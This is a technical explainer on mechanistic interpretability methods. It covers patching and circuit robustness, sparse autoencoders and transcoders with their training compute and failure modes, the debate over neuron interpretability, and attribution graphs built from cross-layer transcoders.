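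Patching can also put a model in a state that no text would produce. In the example with Mary and John, a patched head may signal that "John" is repeated while the rest of the stream still indicates that "Mary" is. The measured effect partly reflects how the model handles this contradiction. Activations from a real prompt are still safer than zeros or noise, because each component takes a value it can have on real text. The model also rescales the stream before each layer, so adding a very large vector shrinks everything else. Researchers can repeat the experiment with different corrupted prompts and check that unrelated predictions stay sensible.

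A circuit may explain a model's behaviour only on the kind of prompt researchers used to find it. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates in which only one name was repeated. They then inserted "Mary had a good day" in the middle, so that both names occurred twice. GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They had expected errors because, in their account of the circuit, the model relies on detecting the repeated name. But some heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the account didn't cover.

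Templates remain popular because natural text rarely contains two versions of a passage that differ in one relevant word and line up token by token. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* says that the result also depends on choices such as the threshold, the measure, the direction of patching and the data, and that researchers usually still report one fixed circuit. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) likewise says that circuit discovery is sensitive to its set-up and to the contrasting prompts.

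Testing for this takes little computation once researchers have found a circuit. They can find the circuit with half the templates and measure its faithfulness on the other half, with new names and objects. They can also repeat the search on random samples of the prompts and keep only the edges that appear in nearly every search. With EAP-IG at five points, each repetition on 100 pairs of short prompts needs on the order of a thousand passes, so even 100 repetitions take less computation than patching every head once.

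## Splitting activations into features with sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A circuit of attention heads and MLPs shows which components a model uses for a task, but it treats each MLP as a single block. Researchers can therefore find that an MLP matters without knowing what it contributed. In Llama-3.1-8B, each MLP has 14,336 neurons and outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers. If the superposition hypothesis is right, that vector is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set. A probe can find one of these directions, but only for a property that someone has already thought of and labelled.

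Dictionary learning looks for feature directions in a model's activations without using labeled examples. Researchers train a second network to rebuild each activation from a few directions, and the learned directions make up the dictionary. They then read the texts that activate each feature most strongly to work out what it represents.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation vector *x* of length *d* into *n* feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and then turns these back into a vector of length *d*. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, use this version at OpenAI:

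$$z = W_{\text{enc}}(x-b), \qquad f = \text{TopK}(z), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b$$

The encoder matrix has one row per feature, and each row produces a score for how strongly that feature's pattern appears in *x*. TopK keeps the *k* highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder matrix has one column per feature, which is the feature's direction. The output adds up the *k* chosen columns, each multiplied by its score. The vector *b* is a learned offset. Training adjusts both matrices and *b* to reduce the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, averaged over many tokens.

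Suppose the dictionary has exactly learned the three arrows at 120 degrees, A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). For the activation (2, 0.1), their scores are 2, −0.91 and −1.09. With *k* = 1, only A stays active, and the decoder returns (2, 0), with a squared error of 0.01. If the dictionary had an arrow halfway between A and B in place of A, the best it could do with that arrow for the activation (2, 0) would be (0.5, 0.87), with a squared error of 3. Training can therefore find the right arrows from the activations alone, provided the model does use a few fixed directions at a time.

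TopK gives every token the same number of active features, whether it is a comma or a technical term. The main alternative, JumpReLU, learns a threshold for each feature, keeps the scores above it and sets the others to zero, so the number varies from token to token. Nothing then limits how many features are active, so the loss needs a penalty. Shabalin and Piotrowski use

$$\lambda \sum_j \tanh\left(4\,f_j\,\|w_j\|\right)$$

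where $w_j$ is the feature's decoder column. Each term is 0 for an inactive feature and close to 1 for any clearly active one, so the sum roughly counts the active features. Older SAEs penalized the sum of the activations instead, which makes every feature read too low. If a feature's true strength is 2, for example, minimizing $(2-f)^2 + 0.4f$ gives 1.8.

Many features can also die during training. A feature that never reaches the top *k* gets no gradient, so training never improves it. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% were dead without countermeasures. They set each feature's encoder row equal to its decoder column at the start of training, so that the feature detects the same direction it writes. They also added a second loss in which the highest-scoring dead features are trained to reconstruct the error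 left by the active ones, which gives the dead features a gradient again. In their largest SAE, with 16 million features, only 7% were dead. Other researchers periodically reset dead features to new random values.

Researchers judge a finished dictionary by how many features are active per token, how much of the activation it fails to rebuild, and how much worse the model predicts text when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. The last result depends heavily on the scale used to report it. The largest GPT-4 dictionary from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI scores 98.2% on a scale where 0% is the loss with the whole residual stream set to zero and 100% is the original model's loss. Even a poor dictionary scores well on this scale, because setting the stream to zero ruins the model's predictions. Gao and colleagues prefer to report how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts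 text equally well. By that measure, GPT-4 with the dictionary inserted was about as good as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

### How a transcoder differs

A transcoder has the same parts, but it reads an MLP's input and tries to predict its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b_1) + b_2, \qquad \text{loss} = \|\text{MLP}(x)-\hat{y}\|^2$$

An SAE trained on an MLP's output can show which features the MLP wrote, but not what caused them. Each transcoder feature has one direction for reading the MLP's input and another for writing its output. Researchers can take the dot product of one feature's output direction and a later feature's input direction to see how strongly the first activates the second through the residual stream. Cross-layer transcoders extend this idea by writing to several later layers. A transcoder has about as many parameters as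 an SAE with the same number of features, but it needs both the MLP's input and output vectors for each token, which doubles the storage required if activations are saved.

Researchers usually can't check whether an SAE or a transcoder finds the right features, because nobody knows what those are. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) avoids this problem by training a five-layer model on children's stories and allowing only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. These neurons already form a sparse dictionary, which a good method should recover. When both methods were given the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, the transcoder's reconstruction error was 1% and the SAE's was 3.8%. The cosine similarity between each neuron's output direction and the nearest learned one, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.71 for the transcoder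 and 0.47 for the SAE.

The test favours the transcoder, because the layer it imitates has exactly the same form. Even so, the transcoder's directions were often far from the true ones, although it predicted the layer's output almost perfectly. A cosine of 0.71 is an angle of about 45 degrees.

### The compute for one layer and for a whole model

A dictionary of 131,072 features for one layer of an 8-billion-parameter model with a width of 4,096 has about 1.07 billion parameters, because the encoder and decoder each have 4,096 × 131,072 weights. Training it on a billion tokens of text, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token, takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Running the model to produce the activations takes up to 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or less for an early layer, because the run can stop there. At the speed and price assumed earlier, training the dictionary takes 4.5 GPU-hours and running the model takes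 11, which together cost about $39.

The balance reverses when researchers want a dictionary for every layer, because one forward pass produces the activations for all of them.

| Dictionaries trained on 1 billion tokens | Number | Training them (FLOP) | Forward passes (FLOP) | GPU-hours | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one sparsity setting | 1 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 16 | $39 |
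| All 32 layers | 32 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 154 | $390 |
| All layers, three sparsity settings | 96 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 441 | $1,100 |
| The same at four positions per layer | 384 | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1,730 | $4,300 |

These figures assume that the GPUs are always busy and that every training run succeeds the first time. They also include the multiplications for every feature on every token, but software that skips the features TopK has set to zero needs much less compute.

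Memory also limits how many dictionaries can be trained at once. A common training method stores each parameter's weight, its gradient and two running averages, at 4 bytes each. A dictionary then takes 17 GB, so an H200 has room for the model and about six dictionaries. To train 96 of them on one GPU, researchers would have to work through 16 groups and run the model again for each. If they start with the early layers and stop each run at the last layer they need, the forward passes take about 94 GPU-hours instead of 11. Storing the activations of all 32 layers would avoid the repeated runs, but they fill about 260 TB, which costs over $5,000 a month at $20 per terabyte, much more than running the model again.

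### Scaling laws and the first very large dictionaries

Anthropic trained dictionaries on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, the largest with 34 million features. The dictionaries included features for the Golden Gate Bridge and for deception, but the researchers cautioned that a feature for lying doesn't show that the model lies. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million features were alive. If training uses the same computation for every feature, about two-thirds of it went to features that did nothing.

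At OpenAI, Gao and colleagues trained their 16-million-feature dictionary on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. They also measured how the error falls as dictionaries grow. If *C* is the compute for training the dictionary, as a fraction of the compute for training GPT-4, the best achievable error was about

$$L = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

An error of 1 is what you would get by always guessing the average activation. Ten times as much compute reduces the second term by about 18%. Increasing compute 10,000-fold, from a billionth of GPT-4's training compute to a hundred-thousandth, lowers the total error from about 0.41 to 0.24. The 0.09 remains however much compute is used, and the researchers suggest that some of it may be noise, or structure that a sum of a few directions can't capture.

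A second formula gives the error for *n* features, *k* of them active, when training continues until the error stops falling. For GPT-4, it gives an error of 0.42 with 131,072 features and 32 active. Allowing 128 active features lowers the error to 0.34. Keeping 32 active but using 16.8 million features would lower it to 0.30, if the formula holds that far beyond the sizes used to fit it. Increasing the number of active features takes less compute than increasing the total, but it gives a person more features to read at each token.

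Larger dictionaries also need more training text. The number of tokens to convergence grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4, where $n$ is the number of features, so compute grows as $n^{1.65}$. Doubling the number of features takes about three times the compute, and a tenfold increase takes about 45 times. Larger language models also need more features to reach the same error.

How well a dictionary reconstructs activations is easy to measure, but it isn't what researchers ultimately care about. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature at a time could hold a separate feature for every possible activation, and so reconstruct them all perfectly without explaining anything. They therefore also tested, among other things, whether some feature tracks a known property, such as the language of a text. Larger dictionaries generally did better on these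 tests too.

### Released suites

Since then, most public work has gone into training moderately sized dictionaries on every layer of open-weight models. The table gives one set of dictionaries from each of five suites, with one dictionary per layer. The GPU-hours are calculated from the sizes at 6 FLOP per parameter and exclude the model's own forward passes.

| Suite | Model | Features per layer | Parameters in the set | GPU-hours per billion tokens |
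|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 16,384 | 2 billion | 8 |
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 131,072 | 34 billion | 143 |
| Qwen-3 transcoders | Qwen3-14B | 163,840 | 67 billion | 280 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3.5-27B | 81,920 | 54 billion | 224 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | 262,144 | 175 billion | 728 |

The dictionaries can have more parameters than the model, and in the last row they have more than six times as many. Running the 27-billion-parameter model on the same billion tokens would take only about 38 GPU-hours.

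A full suite takes several times more compute than one set. Llama Scope covers the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, and adds transcoders. Training one dictionary of each of these four kinds in every layer takes about 570 GPU-hours per billion tokens. Lieberum and colleagues recorded activations from Gemma 2 9B on eight billion tokens for the first Gemma Scope, and training on that many would multiply the figures in the last column by eight. Storage can also be a large part of the cost. At $20 per terabyte per month, storing the 110 PB of data behind Gemma Scope 2 would cost $2.2 million a month, though Google presumably pays less to use its own storage.

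The Qwen-3 transcoders that Hanna and Ameisen used have 163,840 features per layer for every model size, so the smaller models have many more features relative to their width.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, including two mixture-of-experts models, and has two SAEs for every layer, 544 in all. All are for base models except those for the 27-billion-parameter model, which is chat-tuned. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds SAEs for the chat-tuned versions of Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, covering the attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. Its training text is also public, whereas the companies behind Qwen-Scope and both Gemma suites used their own data, so outsiders can't reproduce those SAEs.

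One released dictionary for a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes up 4.3 GB at 4 bytes per number, and encoding a token with it adds about 7% to the model's own computation. Encoding all 32 layers takes about twice as much computation as running the model.

### What goes wrong with dictionaries

If a dictionary reveals the features a model really uses, training it again should produce the same features. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that were identical except for their random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if the other transcoder had one with similar input and output directions (a cosine above 0.7 for both). With 32,000 features per transcoder, about 9,800 were shared. With a million, 22,000 were shared (about 2%), so making the dictionary 32 times as large only roughly doubled the number of shared features.

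A strict match like this can miss real agreement. Two runs might divide the same range of meanings at different points, and Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't look for approximate matches. The figures also come from TopK transcoders. Their JumpReLU transcoders had a substantial number of recurring features with no simple explanation in terms of the model's neurons. Even so, a researcher whose argument depends on one feature should check that it appears in a second training run, which doubles the compute.

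In feature splitting, a feature for mathematics in a small dictionary may become separate features for algebra, geometry and proofs in a larger one, so no dictionary size gives a definitive list of features. Feature absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents both "starts with S" and "the word *short*". Because "short" always starts with S, the dictionary can use one fewer active feature by adding the "starts with S" direction to the feature for "short". The general "starts with S" feature then doesn't activate on "short", so anyone who uses it to find words starting with S will miss that word.

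Matryoshka training is one attempt to prevent this. It trains the dictionary to reconstruct the activation using only its first few thousand features, and again using more, so the general features have to work without the specialized ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that neither splitting nor absorption appeared in their transcoders by default, but that both could appear after some changes to the training.

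Common scores can also make a dictionary look better than it is. SAEs trained on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, often get average scores similar to those of SAEs trained on real models. Some features of real models clearly reflect what the model learned, but the averages don't identify which ones. Features sometimes look worse on closer inspection, too. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a feature that seemed to mean "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to religion.

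Disappointing practical results changed opinions the most. In 2025, Google DeepMind's team and Kantamneni and colleagues both found that SAEs had no real advantage for concepts that researchers could already name. According to Astral Codex Ten, dictionaries generally failed to beat simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

The main reply is that a dictionary can still reveal problems that nobody thought to look for. Anthropic used SAE features to find worrying episodes while it was training Mythos Preview. Google DeepMind also released Gemma Scope 2 in the same year as its negative conclusions. This is a reasonable argument for using a dictionary to form hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by other means, but a much weaker one for paying to train a new dictionary.

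### Whether the neurons already do the job

Researchers built dictionaries because they thought neurons were unsuitable as units of analysis. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) challenged this view by treating an MLP's own neurons as dictionary features. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski's summary, keeping only the strongly active neurons can match learned dictionaries on standard benchmarks.

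To follow the argument, it helps to know that recent models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two readings of the stream:

$$a_i = g(x\cdot w_i^{\text{gate}})\,(x\cdot w_i^{\text{up}})$$

The product can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Different inputs produce the two cases, which push the residual stream in opposite directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two units, one per sign. They keep the 50 or so strongest units for each token and call the result a sparsified MLP.

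They then compared transcoder features with these units in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Many features were near copies of a single neuron, reading and writing almost the same directions. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, such copies make up 9% of the transcoder's features but 64% of its activations, because they are active much more often than the rest. In the 27-billion-parameter version, their share of activations is 83%. It is over half in nearly all the per-layer transcoders at that depth, but close to zero in the earliest layers of Gemma 3 4B.

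Shabalin and Piotrowski also measured how closely each transcoder's response to small changes in its input matched the MLP's. The alignment was about 0.3 for the transcoder they examined most closely, and most of it came from the neuron copies, which reached the same figure alone. All the other features together reached only 0.05. An earlier study had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found copies of them in a transcoder, and removing the copies' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

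The remaining features may depend heavily on how training goes. In the TopK transcoders, many stayed close to their random starting directions. Starting each feature at a neuron's direction instead raised the share of features that read a direction similar to some neuron's from 11% to 92%, with only slightly worse reconstruction. So two very different dictionaries can describe the same layer with about the same reconstruction error, which is then no basis for choosing between them.

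Sparsified neurons can also replace the MLPs in a working model. With one small correction matrix per layer, they matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the MLP outputs less accurately. Part of that advantage may come from the correction matrices, which were trained directly to match those predictions, while the transcoders were used as released.

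Transcoders still rebuild outputs more accurately and detect narrow concepts, such as two-word phrases, that dense models' neurons miss. Their features also keep one meaning over a wider range of activation strengths. A neuron's strongest activations are about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, but its moderate ones mix several meanings. For example, when Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons respond, each with several meanings. The transcoder combines two to four neurons at a time into features that respond only to red. Early layers may also need transcoders. The study covers only dense base models, mostly on English text, and uses automated scores rather than people's judgements.

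Nick Cammarata of Goodfire went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he published on 15 October 2026. *Zoom In*, an article he co-wrote, made a neuron that responds to cats and cars a standard example of polysemanticity, but he now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that it also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. He thinks most neurons that look mixed began by detecting one pattern and later added related ones. One language neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

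His main figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He claims similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters and says a companion paper will give the details.

Some of Cammarata's examples are persuasive because the explanation makes a prediction that could have failed. thezvi describes a neuron that responded to words with "pr", to strings of encoded web addresses and to some Bengali. Once decoded and translated, the addresses and the Bengali also contained "pr" words. The percentages are harder to trust. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL in 2023, and now finds one main meaning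 in about 70% of a random sample of 500. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way, but the model hasn't changed since 2023, so the whole increase comes from better tools and from what counts as one meaning. thezvi also warns against comparing the 1.7% with the 90%, because they come from different models.

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. He also doubts that labelling neurons one by one can give a complete picture, because a neuron for pointed objects might mean something quite different when active with a neuron for socks. The second objection is stronger because it would hold even if Cammarata's 90% were exactly right. A layer can use combinations of neurons to represent more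 features than it has neurons, even if each neuron has one main meaning.

Korznikov and colleagues provide some evidence that this kind of packing can happen. When they trained an ordinary dense MLP to imitate one of their sparse MLPs, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. But they forced a wide layer into a narrow one, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training causes the same packing.

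Cammarata, Shabalin and Piotrowski agree that a neuron's strongest activations are usually interpretable. They disagree about how much of the model's behaviour depends on weaker activations, and they have not settled this with experiments.

### What each view means for a compute budget

If neurons are good enough to use as features, researchers can skip dictionary training. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, or 917,000 poles when each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. Running 100 million tokens through the model and keeping the texts that activate each pole most takes about 1.1 GPU-hours. Training a dictionary of 131,072 features for every layer on a billion tokens takes 154 GPU-hours and leaves 4.2 million features to describe. Most of the saving from using neurons may come from having fewer descriptions to write.

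If neurons fail only in early layers or on narrow concepts, it makes sense to train transcoders only for those layers or concepts. Training transcoders on ten early layers of the same model would take about 45 GPU-hours. The forward passes would add up to 3.5 GPU-hours, because the model can stop after the tenth layer. A second run to check that the features recur would add another 45.

Dictionaries take much more compute to train for mixture-of-experts models. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with fewer than four features per neuron, which they say rules out transcoders for these models in practice. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has about 132,000 neurons in each of its 40 layers, so it would need over 526,000 features per layer. Training those on a billion tokens would take about 360 GPU-hours. Running the model on the same tokens would take about four, because each token uses only 3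 billion of its parameters. However, the neurons in mixture-of-experts models may be easier to interpret. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, another such model, the neuron chosen for a two-word phrase responded to that phrase 20% of the time, compared with almost never in the dense models.

If a dense model already has a public suite of dictionaries, researchers can test both neurons and dictionary features with almost no compute. They can record both in the same forward pass, then set each group to zero and see which changes the behaviour they want to explain. They need to train a new dictionary only if neither does.

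## Tracing a model's steps with attribution graphs

Setting a feature to zero shows whether it affects an answer, but not what activated it or which later features it affects. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for finding these links on a single prompt. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.

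The prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is" is a good test of whether a model reasons in steps. The model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also rely on a direct association between Dallas and Austin, which often appear together in text. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) traces this prompt in Gemma-2 2B with an open-source library of the same name.

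### A linear copy of the model for one prompt

The MLPs' non-linear functions are the main obstacle, so researchers replace every MLP with transcoder features. Ameisen and colleagues prefer a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones. If $a^{m}$ lists the feature activations at layer *m*, the rebuilt MLP output at layer *l* is

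$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{m=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{m \to l}\, a^{m}$$

Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model, but it isn't accurate enough to use in place of the original. A replacement with 10 million features, built for an 18-layer research model, predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. The test prompts were harder than average because the researchers left out those where the original was more than 80% confident.

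Researchers therefore build a local replacement model, which matches the original exactly on one prompt. They run the original on that prompt, record the difference between each rebuilt MLP output and the true one, and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from that run. With its attention weights fixed, an attention head only multiplies vectors by a matrix and adds them up, so every path from one feature to the next is linear. The only non-linear step left is the threshold at which each feature activates.

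### Adding up the contributions

The contribution of a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the amount that one unit of it adds to the target's input, summed over all the linear paths between them. A feature's input, before the threshold, is the sum of its incoming contributions. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the likeliest output tokens and for the constants that researchers added back, which they call error nodes. One backward pass from a target gives the contributions of all earlier nodes to it.

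Suppose that, in a graph much smaller than a real one, the logit for "Austin" receives 3 from a Texas feature, 2 from a feature that promotes capital cities and 1 from an error node. Researchers divide each input's absolute value by the total, which gives shares of 50%, 33% and 17%. If the token "Dallas" supplies 80% of the Texas feature's input, its influence on "Austin" along this path is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. A node's total influence is the sum of such products over every path from it to the output.

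If an error node supplies the other 20% of the Texas feature's input, and the token "capital" supplies all the input to the capital-city feature, then 73% of the influence on "Austin" comes from the tokens and 27% from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call the tokens' share the replacement score. A low score means much of the answer comes from parts of the computation that the features don't capture.

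### From a million edges to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. For one prompt about an acronym, the default settings left 55 nodes. Raising the 80% threshold to 95% left 236, and lowering it to 70% left 27.

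A person then reads the texts that activate each remaining feature, labels it, and groups features with the same role in the prompt into a "supernode". In the Dallas graph, Hanna and colleagues grouped six features at the position of "Dallas", in layers 4 to 20, under the label "Texas". Other groups represent "state", "capital" and the names of capital cities. The Texas group comes between the word "Dallas" and the answer, as expected if the model takes two steps.

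Researchers choose these groups by hand and may choose ones that fit the explanation they expected. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. They therefore treat a finished graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model.

### Testing the graph

Hanna and colleagues first traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found features for California. They then ran the Dallas prompt again, multiplying the Texas features' activations by −4 and setting the California features to 10 times their original values. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%.

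So the model uses information about the state to choose the capital. But activations multiplied by −4 and 10 are far from normal, and the result doesn't show how much of the original answer depended on Texas. A direct association between Dallas and Austin may also have contributed to that answer.

Interventions like this test some parts of a graph better than others. If researchers keep the attention weights fixed, an intervention will almost always confirm a direct edge between two features, because it nearly repeats the calculation that produced the edge. Ameisen and colleagues say the real test is whether the effects continue through later features to the output. They often chose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect, which made their interventions more likely to succeed.

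A broader check gave fairly good results over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the predicted and measured effects ranked in exactly the same order. In another test, they made the same change to the local replacement model and to the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

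### Why cross-layer transcoders are expensive

In a CLT, a feature in the first of *L* layers has *L* output vectors instead of one, a feature in the second layer has *L* − 1, and so on, which makes *L*(*L* + 1)/2 decoder matrices. Gemma-2 2B has 26 layers, so its CLT has 351 decoder matrices instead of 26. The table shows the effect with 16,384 features per layer and a stream of 2,304 numbers, using the GPU speed and the 16 bytes of training memory per parameter assumed earlier.

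| | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder parameters | 1.0 billion | 1.0 billion |
| Decoder parameters | 1.0 billion | 13.2 billion |
| Memory for training | 31 GB | 228 GB |
| GPU-hours per billion tokens | 8 | 59 |

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic estimate the compute needed for larger dictionaries. They estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma-2 2B on a billion tokens would take 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 210 hours on an H100 GPU. For Gemma-2 9B, with 5 million features and 3 billion tokens, they estimate 6.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 3,844 hours. They assume a GPU speed of about 500 trillion FLOP per second. At the 400 trillion FLOP per second and $2.50 per GPU-hour used earlier, the two runs would take about 264 GPU-hours ($660) and 4,800 GPU-hours ($12,000).

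Ameisen and colleagues argue that a CLT is worth the extra computation. It needs fewer features than per-layer transcoders for the same quality, and they found that it did as well or better with the same training compute, depending on the measure. Graphs made with a CLT are also simpler. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from the input to the output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. On another prompt, the replacement score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with per-layer transcoders. They say researchers can still get useful graphs from per-layer transcoders, or from the MLP neurons themselves.

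Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, released an open-source library that reduces the cost in three ways:

- It gives each GPU a share of the features, rather than a full copy of the CLT, so a larger dictionary fits in memory.
- Once few enough features are active, it looks up only their output vectors instead of multiplying by the whole decoder. The break-even point is about 20 active features for a narrow dictionary and 100 for a wide one.
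- It compresses stored activations, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. Draye and colleagues report a saving of up to 3.6 times, but also say that about 20 TB shrank to around 4 TB, which would be a factor of five.

With this library, they trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, on 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. The CLT has about 20 billion parameters, so the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives only 25 GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier. Much of the difference probably comes from moving data, since a CLT needs far more communication between GPUs than per-layer transcoders do, according to Ameisen and colleagues. A computing budget for a CLT should therefore allow for several times the theoretical figure, or be based on the speed measured in a short run.

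### What one graph costs

Researchers train the transcoders once, and anyone who downloads them can then make graphs with far less compute. For Gemma-2 2B, the circuit-tracer library needs a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory, which Google's Colab service offers for free. Hanna and colleagues recommend up to 40 GB for larger models, and tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters. The library saves memory by keeping the transcoders' decoders on disk until it needs them.

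The time depends mainly on the number of backward passes, because each feature in the graph needs its own. According to the *circuit-tracer* documentation, the default limit is 7,500 features. The Dallas prompt has 11 tokens, including the start marker, so 7,500 passes through a 2-billion-parameter model take at most about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, or less than a second at the speed assumed earlier. A real run takes longer, because the library also has to load the decoders and a small GPU is much slower. Without the limit, a prompt ten times as long would take about 100 times as much computation, because it would have about ten times as many active features and each pass would process ten times as many tokens.

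People who don't want to run code can use Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. Hanna and colleagues report that it computes graphs on request for Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-3 4B and lets users change features and see the effect. It also provides feature descriptions written by a language model and lets users save and share their graphs.

At these prices, the compute for a study of hundreds of short prompts can cost almost nothing if suitable transcoders already exist. Without them, researchers may need hundreds or thousands of GPU-hours before they can produce a single graph.

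### Checking reasoning from its graph

A program can also compare many graphs without anyone reading them. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tested whether graphs reveal mistakes in written reasoning. They trained per-layer transcoders for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and had the model solve problems step by step. For each step, they built a graph, pruned it, and calculated statistics such as the number of active features, how strongly they activated and how densely they were connected. They trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was wrong.

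The table gives each method's AUC (guessing scores 0.5). The word problems come from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. The last column shows how many correct steps the graph classifier flags when set to catch 95% of the mistakes.

| Task | Best other method | Graph classifier | Correct steps wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 0.59 | 0.76 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 37% |
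| Maths word problems | 0.63 | 0.70 | 80% |

Ordinary probes trained on each step's average activation did surprisingly badly, scoring at most 0.56 on any task. The graphs therefore seem to contain information that simple probes miss, unlike the dictionary features that Kantamneni and colleagues compared with probes. But the classifier flags far too many correct steps to be useful on word problems. It also transferred poorly between tasks, scoring only 0.57 on word problems after training on arithmetic.

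The shape of the graph contributed little, since removing the measures of how nodes connect lowered the arithmetic score only from 0.92 to 0.91. The statistics on the features' activations and influence mattered more, although researchers still need a graph to calculate influence.

Zhao and colleagues also used a graph to correct a mistake. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 correctly but then multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. A multiplication-related feature in the last layer was unusually active. When they set it to zero, the model added 14 and 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature, but they present both cases as exploratory. They don't intend the method for practical use, because building a graph for every step takes too much computation.

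### Missing steps

An attribution graph can't explain why the model attends to a particular position, because researchers fix the attention weights before they build it. For "Barack Obama spoke. Then Barack", a graph could show that the first "Obama" contributes to the prediction, but not how the attention head located it. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem when Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to features near that option, but it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year. They report many cases where this limitation made their graphs "essentially useless".

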